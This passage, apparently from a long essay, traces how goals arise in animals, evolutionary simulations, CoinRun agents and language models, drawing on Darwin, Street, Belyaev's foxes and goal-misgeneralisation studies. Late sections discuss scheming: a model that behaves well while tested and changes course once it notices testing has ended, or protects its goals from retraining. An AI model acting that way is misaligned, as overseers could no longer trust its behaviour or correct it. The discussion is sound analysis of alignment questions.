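Great foresight could also weaken the filter, because selection acts on what creatures do, whatever their reasons. A creature that wanted only pebble piles but could plan centuries ahead might raise a large family because its descendants would build more piles than it could alone. It would leave as many offspring as a rival that loved its children, so selection wouldn't remove its goal as long as having children remained the best way to get pebbles piled.

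## What animals and people are observed to want

Animals broadly want food, safety, mates and young, but the details differ greatly between species. Some animals kill a sibling as a normal part of growing up, and some never try to breed.

Biologists cannot ask an animal what it wants, so they infer its goals from what it keeps doing and what it gives up to do it. In *Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin warned that an action need not be prompted by a feeling. A caged squirrel pats nuts it cannot eat as if to bury them, and he doubted that it did so for pleasure or to escape discomfort. The word "pursues" may therefore describe only the direction of an animal's behaviour.

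### Brothers, chicks and cubs

A worker honeybee feeds larvae, builds comb, gathers nectar and defends the hive, but rarely lays an egg. Chemical signals from the queen and the brood keep her ovaries inactive. Her mother and sisters carry many of her genes, so her work spreads those genes through the new queens and males the colony raises. If a worker does lay an egg, her sisters usually eat it. The queen mates with a dozen or so males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is less closely related to a half-sister's son (1/8) than to her own brothers, the queen's sons (1/4).

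When the mating season ends, worker bees throw their brothers, the drones, out of the hive to die. Drones gather no food, so this saves honey for the winter. Darwin also wrote that queens kill their daughter queens, though beekeepers more often see a newly emerged queen sting her sisters. He concluded that selection had produced hatred between the nearest relatives because that hatred served the community.

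The Nazca booby, a large seabird, often lays two eggs several days apart. If both hatch, the older chick pushes the younger one out of the nest, usually within days, and the parents let it die. Suppose the older chick has a 60% chance of surviving with a sibling in the nest and 68% without one, while the younger has a 10% chance. Killing the younger chick raises the older one's chance by 8 points and lowers the younger one's by 10, but the younger one's loss counts for half because the two share half their genes. Selection on the older chick then favours killing, even though the parents, who are equally related to both, end up with fewer surviving chicks on average. Real booby parents don't intervene, which suggests that they gain little from a second healthy chick. The second egg seems to be a backup in case the first fails.

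When new male lions take over a pride, they often kill its small cubs. Males usually keep a pride for only two or three years, and a lioness with surviving cubs may not mate again for most of that time. If she loses them, she comes into season much sooner, and the new males father her next litter. A male doesn't need to understand any of this to kill the cubs; he only needs to be hostile to unfamiliar cubs just after a takeover.

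Male antechinuses, mouse-like marsupials from Australia, die at about a year old, after a single mating season that lasts a few weeks. A male may mate for hours at a time, and his stress hormones rise until his immune system fails and infections or internal bleeding kill him. The females all breed at about the same time, and each mates with several males, whose sperm compete. A male that mated less would father fewer young this season and would probably not live to the next. A male presumably doesn't want to die, but his drive to survive is too weak to make him stop mating.

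In some animals, one goal overrides another with less obvious benefit. Swallows and house martins feed their chicks devotedly, but late in the autumn many fly south and leave the last brood to starve. Darwin cites the naturalist John Blackwall, who examined 36 nests over two autumns and found dead chicks in 12 and abandoned eggs in another 8. Darwin wasn't sure that selection had favoured this. The urge to migrate might prevail because it lasts all day, while the urge to feed the chicks weakens whenever they are out of sight. Selection may also have favoured leaving, since a parent that waited for the frost could die along with its brood.

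The goals of these species vary widely. Several of the species either do not love their relatives or do not put their own survival first, which someone who had met only humans and dogs might not expect. But the workers, chicks and males all behave in ways that put more copies of their genes into later generations, and no known species devotes itself to anything like counting sand.

### A conscience for bees

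Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if it became as intelligent as a human. He reasoned that hunger and anger are strong but brief, and hard to recall vividly once satisfied, whereas attachment to companions is always present. An animal that remembers its past will therefore keep comparing a faded impulse that it obeyed with a lasting one that it ignored, and will find this painful. For example, a swallow that left its chicks behind to migrate would feel intense remorse at the end of its journey if it had a human memory.

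He did not expect all these consciences to agree. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would surely want a milder solution to population growth. In a note to a later edition, Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Sidgwick's objection is an early version of the convergence view, which Armstrong argued against, that intelligence leads very different creatures towards the same few goals. In Darwin's view, intelligence would give the bee a conscience, but what she thought was right would depend on her instincts. Neither man could test his view, and Darwin's reply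 shows only that intelligence had not always led humans to mild solutions.

Over a century later, the philosopher Sharon Street used the same kind of example in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) to argue against *moral realism*, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. She begins with judgements that people make nearly everywhere, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who helps us deserves help in return. The opposite judgements are just as easy to state, but hardly anyone makes them, and a creature that did would leave few descendants.

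Street thinks that selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these steered the judgements people later formed in words. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a moral opinion. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them. This example is too simple, since real lionesses often fight to protect their cubs, sometimes in groups. If we had evolved more like social insects, each of us might value our own survival only as far as it helped the community.

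The realist now has to explain how selection is related to the moral truth. If they are unrelated, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer, and we would arrive only by luck. Street calls this extremely unlikely, given the huge number of possible judgements, so this step is a counting argument. It is a better one than most because it includes a premise about how we came to have our values, through a process unrelated to the truth. She also denies that careful reflection can correct our values, since we can only test some of them against others, and selection has influenced all of them.

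The realist may answer instead that our ancestors left more descendants because they could recognize moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who felt they had to protect their children left more descendants because they protected them, and adding that the feeling was true explains nothing further.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends the realist against Street's dilemma by considering two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then selection has led us to many true judgements without detecting any moral truth, because it made us enjoy and value many of the same things. If that claim is false, the realist can accept that many of our values are mistaken. Skarsaune concludes that in either case the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. The reply works, but in the second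 case the realist has to accept a scepticism that Street thought far-fetched.

This dispute affects one part of Häggström's "tall order", the set of claims that would have to be true for any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and do it. If Street is right, there is no independent moral truth for the superior bee to discover. Skarsaune's view allows for one, but the bee would still have to be able to learn it and then care about it.

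### What mammals have in common

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look for what stays constant beneath this variety. They propose that human values have three parts: values we share with other mammals, human powers of thought, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the first, they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and a system for panic and grief that makes a young animal cry when its mother leaves. These systems depend largely on old structures deep in the brain, which differ less between species than the outer layers that do most of our thinking.

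Sarma and Hay want to use this in designing AI. Some researchers hope to build machines that learn what people value by watching what they do, and such a machine needs an initial guess. Starting from the mammalian systems might let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer dangerous mistakes while learning. For example, a household robot that accounted only for nutrition might cook the family's cat, but one that started with some idea of attachment would have a reason not to.

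They also suspect that people disagree less than it seems. If one friend wants Indian food for the spices and another wants Italian for the noodles, both will be happy with Thai. Similarly, a conflict between two cultures might come from different ways of satisfying the same mammalian needs.

Sarma and Hay propose this without reporting an experiment, but they suggest inferring goals separately from videos of people and videos of other mammals to see how well they match. People plausibly share these systems with other mammals, but knowing the systems is not enough to predict what an animal will do. The lion that kills cubs, the lioness that nurses them and the antechinus that mates itself to death are all mammals. The same seven systems can produce all of this behaviour, depending on how strong each one is and what triggers it. From the list alone, a machine could determine that humans have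 a capacity for care, but not whether they extend it to a neighbour's child.

### Where people depart from fitness

Many people limit how many children they have. More than half of all countries now have birth rates below about 2.1 children per woman, the level that would keep a population steady. South Korea's rate in 2023 was about 0.7, which without migration would make each generation about a third the size of the one before. Couples who use contraception want sex, and they usually want to take good care of the children they have, but few want as many descendants as they could raise. Sperm banks have to recruit donors, although a man who wanted descendants for their own sake would pay to donate.

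Monks and nuns give up having children. A celibate son may still help to spread his family's genes, for instance if his brothers can then inherit the farm undivided, but this can't explain a hermit who has cut himself off from his relatives. People also do a great deal for those who will never help them in return. They give kidneys to strangers and run sanctuaries for elderly donkeys. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly in secret, to prove that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is a whole number greater than 2. It is hard to see how a desire to know this could have helped our ancestors on the savannah to survive or reproduce.

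On one reading, people still have the proxy goals of their ancestors, but their conditions have changed. Other animals give clear examples. Darwin mentions a goose, described by the naturalist John James Audubon, that could not fly because someone had pinioned its wings. When the migration season came, it set off on foot on a journey of probably more than a thousand miles. Animals without human intelligence can also direct care beyond its original targets. Darwin knew a dog that was friends with a sick cat and licked her whenever it passed her, and a zookeeper told him that a small monkey had attacked a fierce baboon to save the keeper's life.

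On the other reading, intelligence and culture have given people final goals that selection never gave them. Street accepts that we can notice a tendency in ourselves, think about it and decide to fight it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a stronger claim by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, that evolution undermines our confidence in selfish values but not in universal benevolence. Their argument works only if universal benevolence has a source other than selection. If concern for distant strangers is just misdirected parental care, then selection explains it too, and evolution undermines our confidence in it as much as in selfish values.

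The speed of the change doesn't show which interpretation is right. Birth rates have fallen much faster than genes could change, but an old desire would lead to new behaviour just as quickly once somebody invented the pill.

A more useful test would be to see what a person's concern responds to. If kindness to animals is misdirected parental care, it should follow the signs that mark a human baby, such as large eyes, a round face and a cry. It should be strong for seal pups and almost absent for shrimps. If reasoning has widened the goal, some people should come to care about shrimps after hearing an argument that shrimps feel pain, and should go on caring when nobody is there to approve. Both seem to happen. Furry animals attract more sympathy than crustaceans, but some people also campaign for the welfare of farmed shrimps, and they are unlikely to be responding to a resemblance to babies.

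A similar test for mathematics would remove the outside rewards that people might do it for. Wiles worked in secret, which counts a little against the idea that he wanted applause, though he could expect plenty if he succeeded. He had been fascinated by Fermat's Last Theorem since he was ten, and curiosity about puzzles is an old and useful trait that can extend to puzzles with no use. Contraception fits the first reading best, since it lets people satisfy old desires without the pregnancies that used to result.

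Both readings can also be true of the same person. Someone may begin with ordinary sympathy for a dog, decide that suffering is what matters, and end up defending animals that arouse no sympathy. Sympathy was the starting point, and reasoning changed what the goal covered. An evolved creature holds the resulting goal, but selection did not supply it, so it would not be an evolved goal in the sense used so far.

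### Foxes that want company

Breeders can change what animals want by choosing which ones become parents. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk to see what selection for tameness alone would do. His colleague Lyudmila Trut describes the first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. In later years his team typically allowed no more than 4 or 5% of male offspring and about 20% of female offspring to breed.

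The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month by offering it food by hand and trying to stroke it. When the pup was seven or eight months old, the team put it in one of three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes tolerated handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

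Elite foxes made up 2% of that generation (Scientific American, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*). Their share was 10% in the seventh generation and kept rising (Undark, *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*).

| Generation | Elite share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | about 2% | Scientific American |
| 7th | 10% | Undark |
| 10th | 18% | Trut |
| 20th | 35% | Trut |
| 30th to 35th | 70 to 80% | Trut |

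To check whether friendly mothers were simply raising friendly pups, the team gave newborns to foster mothers and moved embryos between females that reacted differently to people. Trut reports that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how farm foxes defended themselves against the experimenter. A later comparison in Finland also points to inheritance. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) reports that the offspring of foxes from a line with more than 30 generations of selection were less fearful than ordinary farm foxes and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. Hybrids were in between. The groups were small, with at most 19 foxes in each.

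*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late 1800s. Wild foxes mostly refused to breed there, and females often ate their young, so the farms had already been selecting foxes that could cope with people. A photograph from 1922 shows a breeder holding a fox in his arms, and in 1928 the same breeder supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. Many popular accounts instead say that Belyaev started with wild foxes and turned them into pets in about ten generations.

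Trut had already written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. Given the longer history, Lord and colleagues think Belyaev was selecting from differences already present among the foxes, which would explain why they changed so fast. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, an earlier genetic study, had drawn the same conclusion from the rapid early response.

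Lord and colleagues also dispute the claim that selecting for tameness produced floppy ears, patchy coats and other physical changes, because many of these traits had already appeared on the Canadian farms. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their test for such traits too restrictive. Lord and colleagues still accept that the difference in behaviour is heritable.

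The fox experiment is good evidence that selective breeding can quickly make an existing want much stronger, but poor evidence that it can create an entirely new one. Young foxes already form bonds with their families. In the tame line, fear of strangers appears at nine weeks or later instead of six, which leaves more time to bond with humans. The tame foxes also kept their other drives. In group tests, pups competing for a handler's attention snarled fiercely at each other.

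### One family tree

Lions, antechinuses, foxes and people inherited much of the biology behind their emotions from the same early mammals, so their similarities should count as closer to one observation than four. Bees are more independent evidence. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, before either line cared for its young, and both lines now include animals that feed helpless offspring, so such care can evidently evolve more than once. The evidence is still not fully independent, because bees and mammals share a distant ancestor and both evolved in a world where nearly every animal has to find food and avoid being eaten.

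All these creatures also come from processes that keep whatever gets copied. Belyaev's team chose the parents, but a fox could contribute to the next generation only by having pups. These examples show that evolved goals are at least this varied, but not how much of the space of possible goals they fill, because a goal that would make a population die out would be missing from the sample however easy it was to build.

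## Experiments with learners that had no human data

Simulations can include goals that are missing from nature because the populations that had them died out. Researchers can start thousands of populations with random goals and see which populations last. They can also train a single artificial learner on a reward they choose, then put it somewhere new to see what it pursues. The learners in the best-known experiments of both kinds never read human text or copied a person, so their goals could come only from selection, training or the way researchers built them.

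### Creatures that inherit what they like

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes the classic experiment. Simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls that hurt them. Nobody scored the creatures. They reproduced if they gathered enough energy, and died if they ran out of energy or health.

Each creature had two small neural networks. Its action network turned what it sensed into a move, and its evaluation network turned the same information into a single number for how good the situation was. If the number rose after a move, the creature became more likely to make that move again in similar circumstances, and if the number fell, less likely. Genes set the starting weights of both networks, but only the action network changed with experience. A creature whose evaluation network gave high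 scores near carnivores would learn to approach them, and would probably die before it could pass on that preference.

Ackley and Littman compared these creatures with some that could learn but inherited nothing from successful parents, some that evolved but could not learn, some with fixed random networks, and some that moved at random. Populations that both learned and evolved were the most likely to survive to the end of the simulation. However, the original paper left out many settings and gave no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature, stopping a trial after 2,000 steps if any creatures were still alive.

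| Population | Mean survival in steps | Still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Evolution and learning together again did best, but adding evolution to learning increased survival by only about 6%. Evolution alone did slightly worse than moving at random.

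These figures are weak evidence of what long selection would produce, because each trial lasted only 2,000 steps. In the rebuilt world, a creature with full energy can walk for 333 steps without eating, about a sixth of a trial. Some effects that Ackley and Littman reported appeared only after more than three million steps.

One of those effects was that learned behaviour gradually became innate. Early creatures had to learn to approach plants, but their descendants did so from birth. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*. Ackley and Littman also described *shielding*, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. Suppose a creature flees carnivores by reflex. If a mutation makes its evaluation network rate carnivores highly, the reflex may keep the creature too far away to learn to approach them, so the mutation does little harm and can spread by chance.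 The population would then carry a goal that could kill it, but an observer who watched only its behaviour would see nothing wrong. The population that Ackley and Littman followed for longest eventually died out.

Selection may not always keep a creature's goals close to fitness. Once reflexes produce the behavior that a goal used to produce, they can shield the goal from selection, and it can drift.

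Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, roughly of the form "if this sensor is high, tend to go north; otherwise, try the next rule". These creatures lasted 1,277 steps on average with learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone. Even the second group outlasted the network creatures that had both learning and evolution. How a creature represented its world affected survival more here than whether its population evolved. But Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not examine what the creatures had come to like, so we can't tell how the change affected their goals.

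### Selecting for binary digits

In Ackley and Littman's world, it was fairly easy for creatures to evolve to like the right things. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation network received signals for the creature's health and energy, which also determined whether it died or reproduced. Evolution only had to connect more health and energy to "good".

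Batali and Grundy removed these hints. One of their worlds has sixteen states, each written as four binary digits, and each of four actions flips one digit. A state with exactly two 1s adds a point of fitness, a state with three or four subtracts a point, and the rest make no difference. Since every action flips a digit, a creature can't stay in a good state. The best it can do is alternate between states with two 1s and states with one, which averages half a point per step.

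Nothing in this world resembles food or a mate. Yet across three such worlds, some of Batali and Grundy's populations evolved "motivation systems" that judged the effects of actions on fitness fairly accurately. A creature that likes numbers with two 1s in them is about as strange as Yudkowsky and Soares's birds with their prime-numbered nests, but selection could produce it quite easily because those numbers increased fitness.

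This result supports the idea that the familiar list of animal goals depends on how life works on Earth and not on selection itself. But the experiment can show only a little about nature, because a person chose to make reproduction depend on binary digits. A creature with a body would still need energy, whatever its other goals.

Batali and Grundy also found that the evolved motivation systems were wrong in systematic ways, and that these distortions often helped. Some made important features of the world easier to learn. A creature can therefore do better by wanting something slightly different from what selection rewards.

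### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a precise question. Take a particular learner, a set R of reward functions it could have, and a range of environments it might be born into. Give the learner a reward function r from R, place it in an environment chosen at random, and let it live out its life, learning to collect as much reward as it can. Its life is a history, h, and a fitness function F gives that history a score. The *optimal reward function* is

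r* = the r in R with the highest average F(h).

The learner receives only rewards and never observes the fitness function F. The best reward also depends on the learner, so two learners with the same environments and fitness function may need different rewards.

In the main example, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners change from one life to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The shortest walk between two corners takes five steps, so even an agent that goes straight from water to food has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) of arriving too thirsty to eat.

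Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They let agents live for 75,000 steps with each function. The best one was

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

These rewards penalize an agent for being hungry and add a penalty of 0.04 if it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty had to be about right, because an agent penalized too heavily for thirst drank enough but didn't eat often enough.

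The penalty helps because the agent's life is short compared with what it has to learn. Given unlimited time, its learning method would find the best behaviour for any of these rewards, so even an agent rewarded only for being fed would learn to drink. In a short life, the agent has to discover, mostly by accident, that a drink now makes a meal possible several steps later in another room. A small penalty for thirst gives it an immediate reason to drink while it is learning this.

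The negative rewards for hunger probably help in a different way, by encouraging exploration. The agent starts out expecting a reward near zero from every action. If each ordinary step gives it −0.05, actions it has tried soon look worse than actions it hasn't, so it tries new ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest reward, a positive number for being fed and zero for everything else, did very badly because it didn't encourage exploration in this way.

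The reward values show what the agent would do if its world changed. If the food disappeared, it would learn to stay by the water, because being hungry but not thirsty would be the best state left, even though this would add nothing to its fitness. If thirst stopped interfering with eating, it would learn to stay by the food and ignore the water, because being fed is rewarded far more than avoiding thirst. Once fed, it would even prefer being thirsty, a preference with no obvious purpose. Agents were so rarely free of hunger that this part of the reward may hardly have mattered.

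Singh and colleagues also produced something like play. In another world, two boxes held food, and an agent had to open a box and eat before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made the moment when a box was opening less unpleasant than ordinary hunger, so agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat when food arrived. Agents with fitness-based rewards had no reason to touch the boxes until then, so they still had to learn how to get the food.

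An observer would probably say that these agents were curious about boxes. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, compares such behaviour with that of real animals. Rhesus monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates doing something for its own sake from doing it for a biological reward. Selection can produce both kinds of reward, which differ in how directly they are connected to reproductive success.

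These results agree with the economic models in which a liking for food makes up for an animal's limited knowledge, but here researchers found the rewards by searching with a working learner. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes a method that evolves reward functions as small programs instead of trying every function in a list, and some of these functions also led to better learning than the natural reward for the task.

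The search covered only a limited set of rewards. All 3,240 functions in the first world were about hunger and thirst, so none could have favoured paperclips or a particular square on the grid. The experiment therefore shows that the best goal for a limited learner can differ from fitness, but not how far it could differ if the search included more kinds of reward. Both extra goals, water and opening boxes, were also steps towards getting food, as we would expect if goals are selected because they help a learner do something else.

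### Running past the coin

Most AI developers train a network by gradient descent rather than breeding their systems over generations. The best-known test of what such a network ends up pursuing uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin provides the only reward, and touching an obstacle kills the character. The game can generate any number of levels, so researchers can check whether an agent that has mastered some can play others.

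Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on video game levels with a coin at the end, then moved the coin. The agent still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but uses its competence for something its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of ability, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

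An agent's score can hide this. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a later team trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then put the coins in random places. The agent collected 59% of them, but a baseline agent collected 55.5%, because a character running through a level often hits the coin in passing. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent didn't seek out the coin, and continued to the right after missing it.

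The agent could not have learned from ordinary training which goal its designers intended, because "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level. Its inductive bias determined which one it learned. Going right may have been easier to learn because it gives useful guidance at every step, whereas the coin matters only near the end.

Langosco and colleagues trained further agents and found that putting the coin in a random place in only a couple of per cent of levels was enough to remove most of the problem. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 levels have a moved coin, and that an agent which just runs right misses 41% of those coins, as the later team's agent did. It loses the reward in about 820 levels, less than 1% of the total. That loss is tiny, but it always gives agents that go for the coin an advantage, so gradient descent can act on it repeatedly.

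A vast number of rules would have fitted those levels without being about coins. For example, an agent could have memorised where to go in each unusual level and run right everywhere else. Instead, the agents mostly learned to get the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an even clearer case. When training levels had coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, agents could find coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one.

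A few examples that distinguish two goals won't always be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training in which such levels are rare. An agent trained to do well on average can neglect them and still come close to the best possible average. They proved that this can't happen if training minimises the agent's worst-case *regret*, the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. In their grid worlds, methods that sought out and trained on high-regret levels were more reliable than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal solution.

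### How far is the right-hand wall from the coin?

On the training levels, the goals of running right and reaching the coin led to identical behaviour, so the distance between them was zero by a measure like Skalse and Abate's. On a level with the coin behind the starting point, an agent could run right perfectly but never reach the coin, and so earn no reward. Moving the coin therefore changed the distance between the goals, even though the agent stayed the same.

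Langosco and colleagues also tested what sort of substitute goals appear. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. The training reward was the same whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, so its choice could be called goal misgeneralisation if they wanted lines or correct behaviour if they wanted yellow things.

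In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests and used up a key on each one. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was a useful instrumental goal. When tested with more keys than chests, the agents still collected keys they would never need. In the same way, an AI might come to value something like money or computing power for its own sake if having more of it always helped during training.

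All these substitutes were places, colours or objects that had regularly appeared with the reward during the agents' own training. None was an evolved goal. The agents weren't hungry and had no rivals, so they had nothing to learn about food or status. Their goals were far from those of animals in goal space simply because their world consisted of things like coins and walls.

A critic could say that a habit of going right shouldn't be called a "goal", and Belrose and Pope's goal reductionism fits this agent well. The agent probably doesn't picture the right-hand wall the way the woman travelling to Leeds pictures her sister. But it gets past obstacles it has never seen and still ends up in the same place, which a fixed sequence of button presses couldn't do. Designers who wanted the agent to get the coin would have the same problem whether they called its behaviour a goal or a habit.

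### What networks learn when several answers fit

Experiments on inductive bias address the same question with simpler tasks, such as sorting pictures into two classes. W. Ronny Huang, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained bad networks by adding a reward for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. Belrose and Pope cite the results in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The bad networks got nearly everything right in training but less than 53% right on new cases, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same data produced a network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

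The bad solutions therefore exist, and gradient descent can reach them when training rewards them. Huang and colleagues argue that it normally doesn't because good solutions occupy much wider regions in the space of possible weights. When there are many weights, small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. In a network with a million weights, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has about 10<sup>4,321</sup> times the volume.

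If this is right, choosing weights at random should work about as well as training, provided we keep only the networks that fit the data. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). For a realistic network, almost every random choice of weights would fail to fit the data, so they used a mathematical approximation to estimate how often each function would appear among the networks that did fit. They then trained many networks by gradient descent and recorded which functions these learned. The two sets of frequencies matched well. The most frequent functions were simple and made few mistakes on new cases.

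The match isn't perfect. In experiments with few training examples, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that making networks wider improved those trained by gradient descent but not those chosen at random. Gradient descent evidently adds its own bias, at least in some conditions.

Mingard and colleagues returned to the subject in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using small networks that compute yes-or-no functions. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 2<sup>128</sup> such functions, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and nearly all of them have no pattern. With each extra bit of complexity, the number of functions roughly doubles, but the chance that random weights produce any particular function roughly halves. As a group, complicated functions are therefore not much more likely to appear than simple ones, even though there are far more of them.

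That is close to the rule, in the invented world of twenty features, that gave each length of list the same total weight. Under that rule, animal goals were uncommon but not vanishingly rare. The resemblance doesn't show how common such goals would be in any real system, because which goals are simple for a real network depends on its design and its data. But it is experimental evidence against giving every set of outcomes equal weight.

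These results help both sides of the dispute about counting arguments. They confirm that counting functions is a very poor way to predict how networks behave, as Belrose and Pope's example of addition suggested. But they also show that counting the weight settings that produce each function works quite well. A counting argument for scheming could therefore be sound if most of the weight settings that score well in training produce schemers, though nobody knows how to check this for a large system.

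Belrose and Pope think the evidence on inductive bias counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when it noticed a subtle sign that it was no longer being tested. This tendency can't be absolute, because a chess network learns to react very differently to two positions that differ by one pawn when the difference affects who wins. But training never rewards a schemer for stopping its good behaviour, so Belrose and Pope's argument has some merit. Image classifiers can't be used to test it, because they would gain nothing by waiting until testing ended to change their behaviour.

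A preference for simple answers also doesn't guarantee the intended answer. When a network sorts pictures, a simple rule that fits thousands of examples is usually close to the one people have in mind. In CoinRun, the simple rule was probably to go right. The same kind of bias that lets networks succeed on new examples can therefore lead them to pursue a substitute goal, if the substitute is easier to learn and no training example contradicts it.

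### From small worlds to large systems

The learners in these experiments acquired goals about coins, keys, health and thirst, whereas a uniform draw from goal space would nearly always give a goal with no pattern. Some learners acquired the intended goal, and others acquired something that had accompanied it in training. Singh and colleagues' agents are a special case because the researchers deliberately chose their rewards, and the best reward differed from the training objective.

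Part of this should hold for systems of any size. When two goals would receive the same reward in training, the experiments give good reason to think that training will usually favour patterns that are easy for the learner to represent. They give no reason to expect the learner's goals to resemble an animal's unless something in the training environment or the data makes such goals useful or familiar.

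The size of the error in CoinRun is much harder to generalize to other systems. CoinRun has one obvious substitute goal, and researchers who know about it can move the coin. A system that works in offices and on the internet encounters far more coincidences, and its designers may not think to break the one that matters. But broad training also breaks many coincidences without anyone planning it, as the levels with scattered coins did, and we can't tell from CoinRun which effect is larger.

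Small learners also lack some abilities that matter for the largest risks. The CoinRun agent doesn't know that it is in training or that people might change its weights, so it can't behave well in order to protect its goal. Its failure to do so isn't evidence about whether a more capable system would. Its mistake was easy to see once somebody moved the coin, but a system that understood the purpose of the test might get the coin.

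The most important difference between CoinRun agents and language models may be what they were trained on. A CoinRun agent could not have learned a human-like goal from coins and walls. A language model is trained on human writing, so a human-like goal could be one of the easiest patterns for it to represent.

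## The values of language models trained on human text

Language models are trained on writing by evolved creatures, a complication that the original argument about strange goals didn't address in this form. A language model has never been hungry or had a rival, but it was trained to continue text by people who have, including love letters, ransom notes, obituaries and domestic quarrels.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. During *post-training*, developers use example conversations, ratings and tasks with checkable answers to turn it into a helpful assistant. The model can acquire human wants during pretraining, and post-training can then strengthen some of them, suppress others or add new goals.

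### Inheritance through writing

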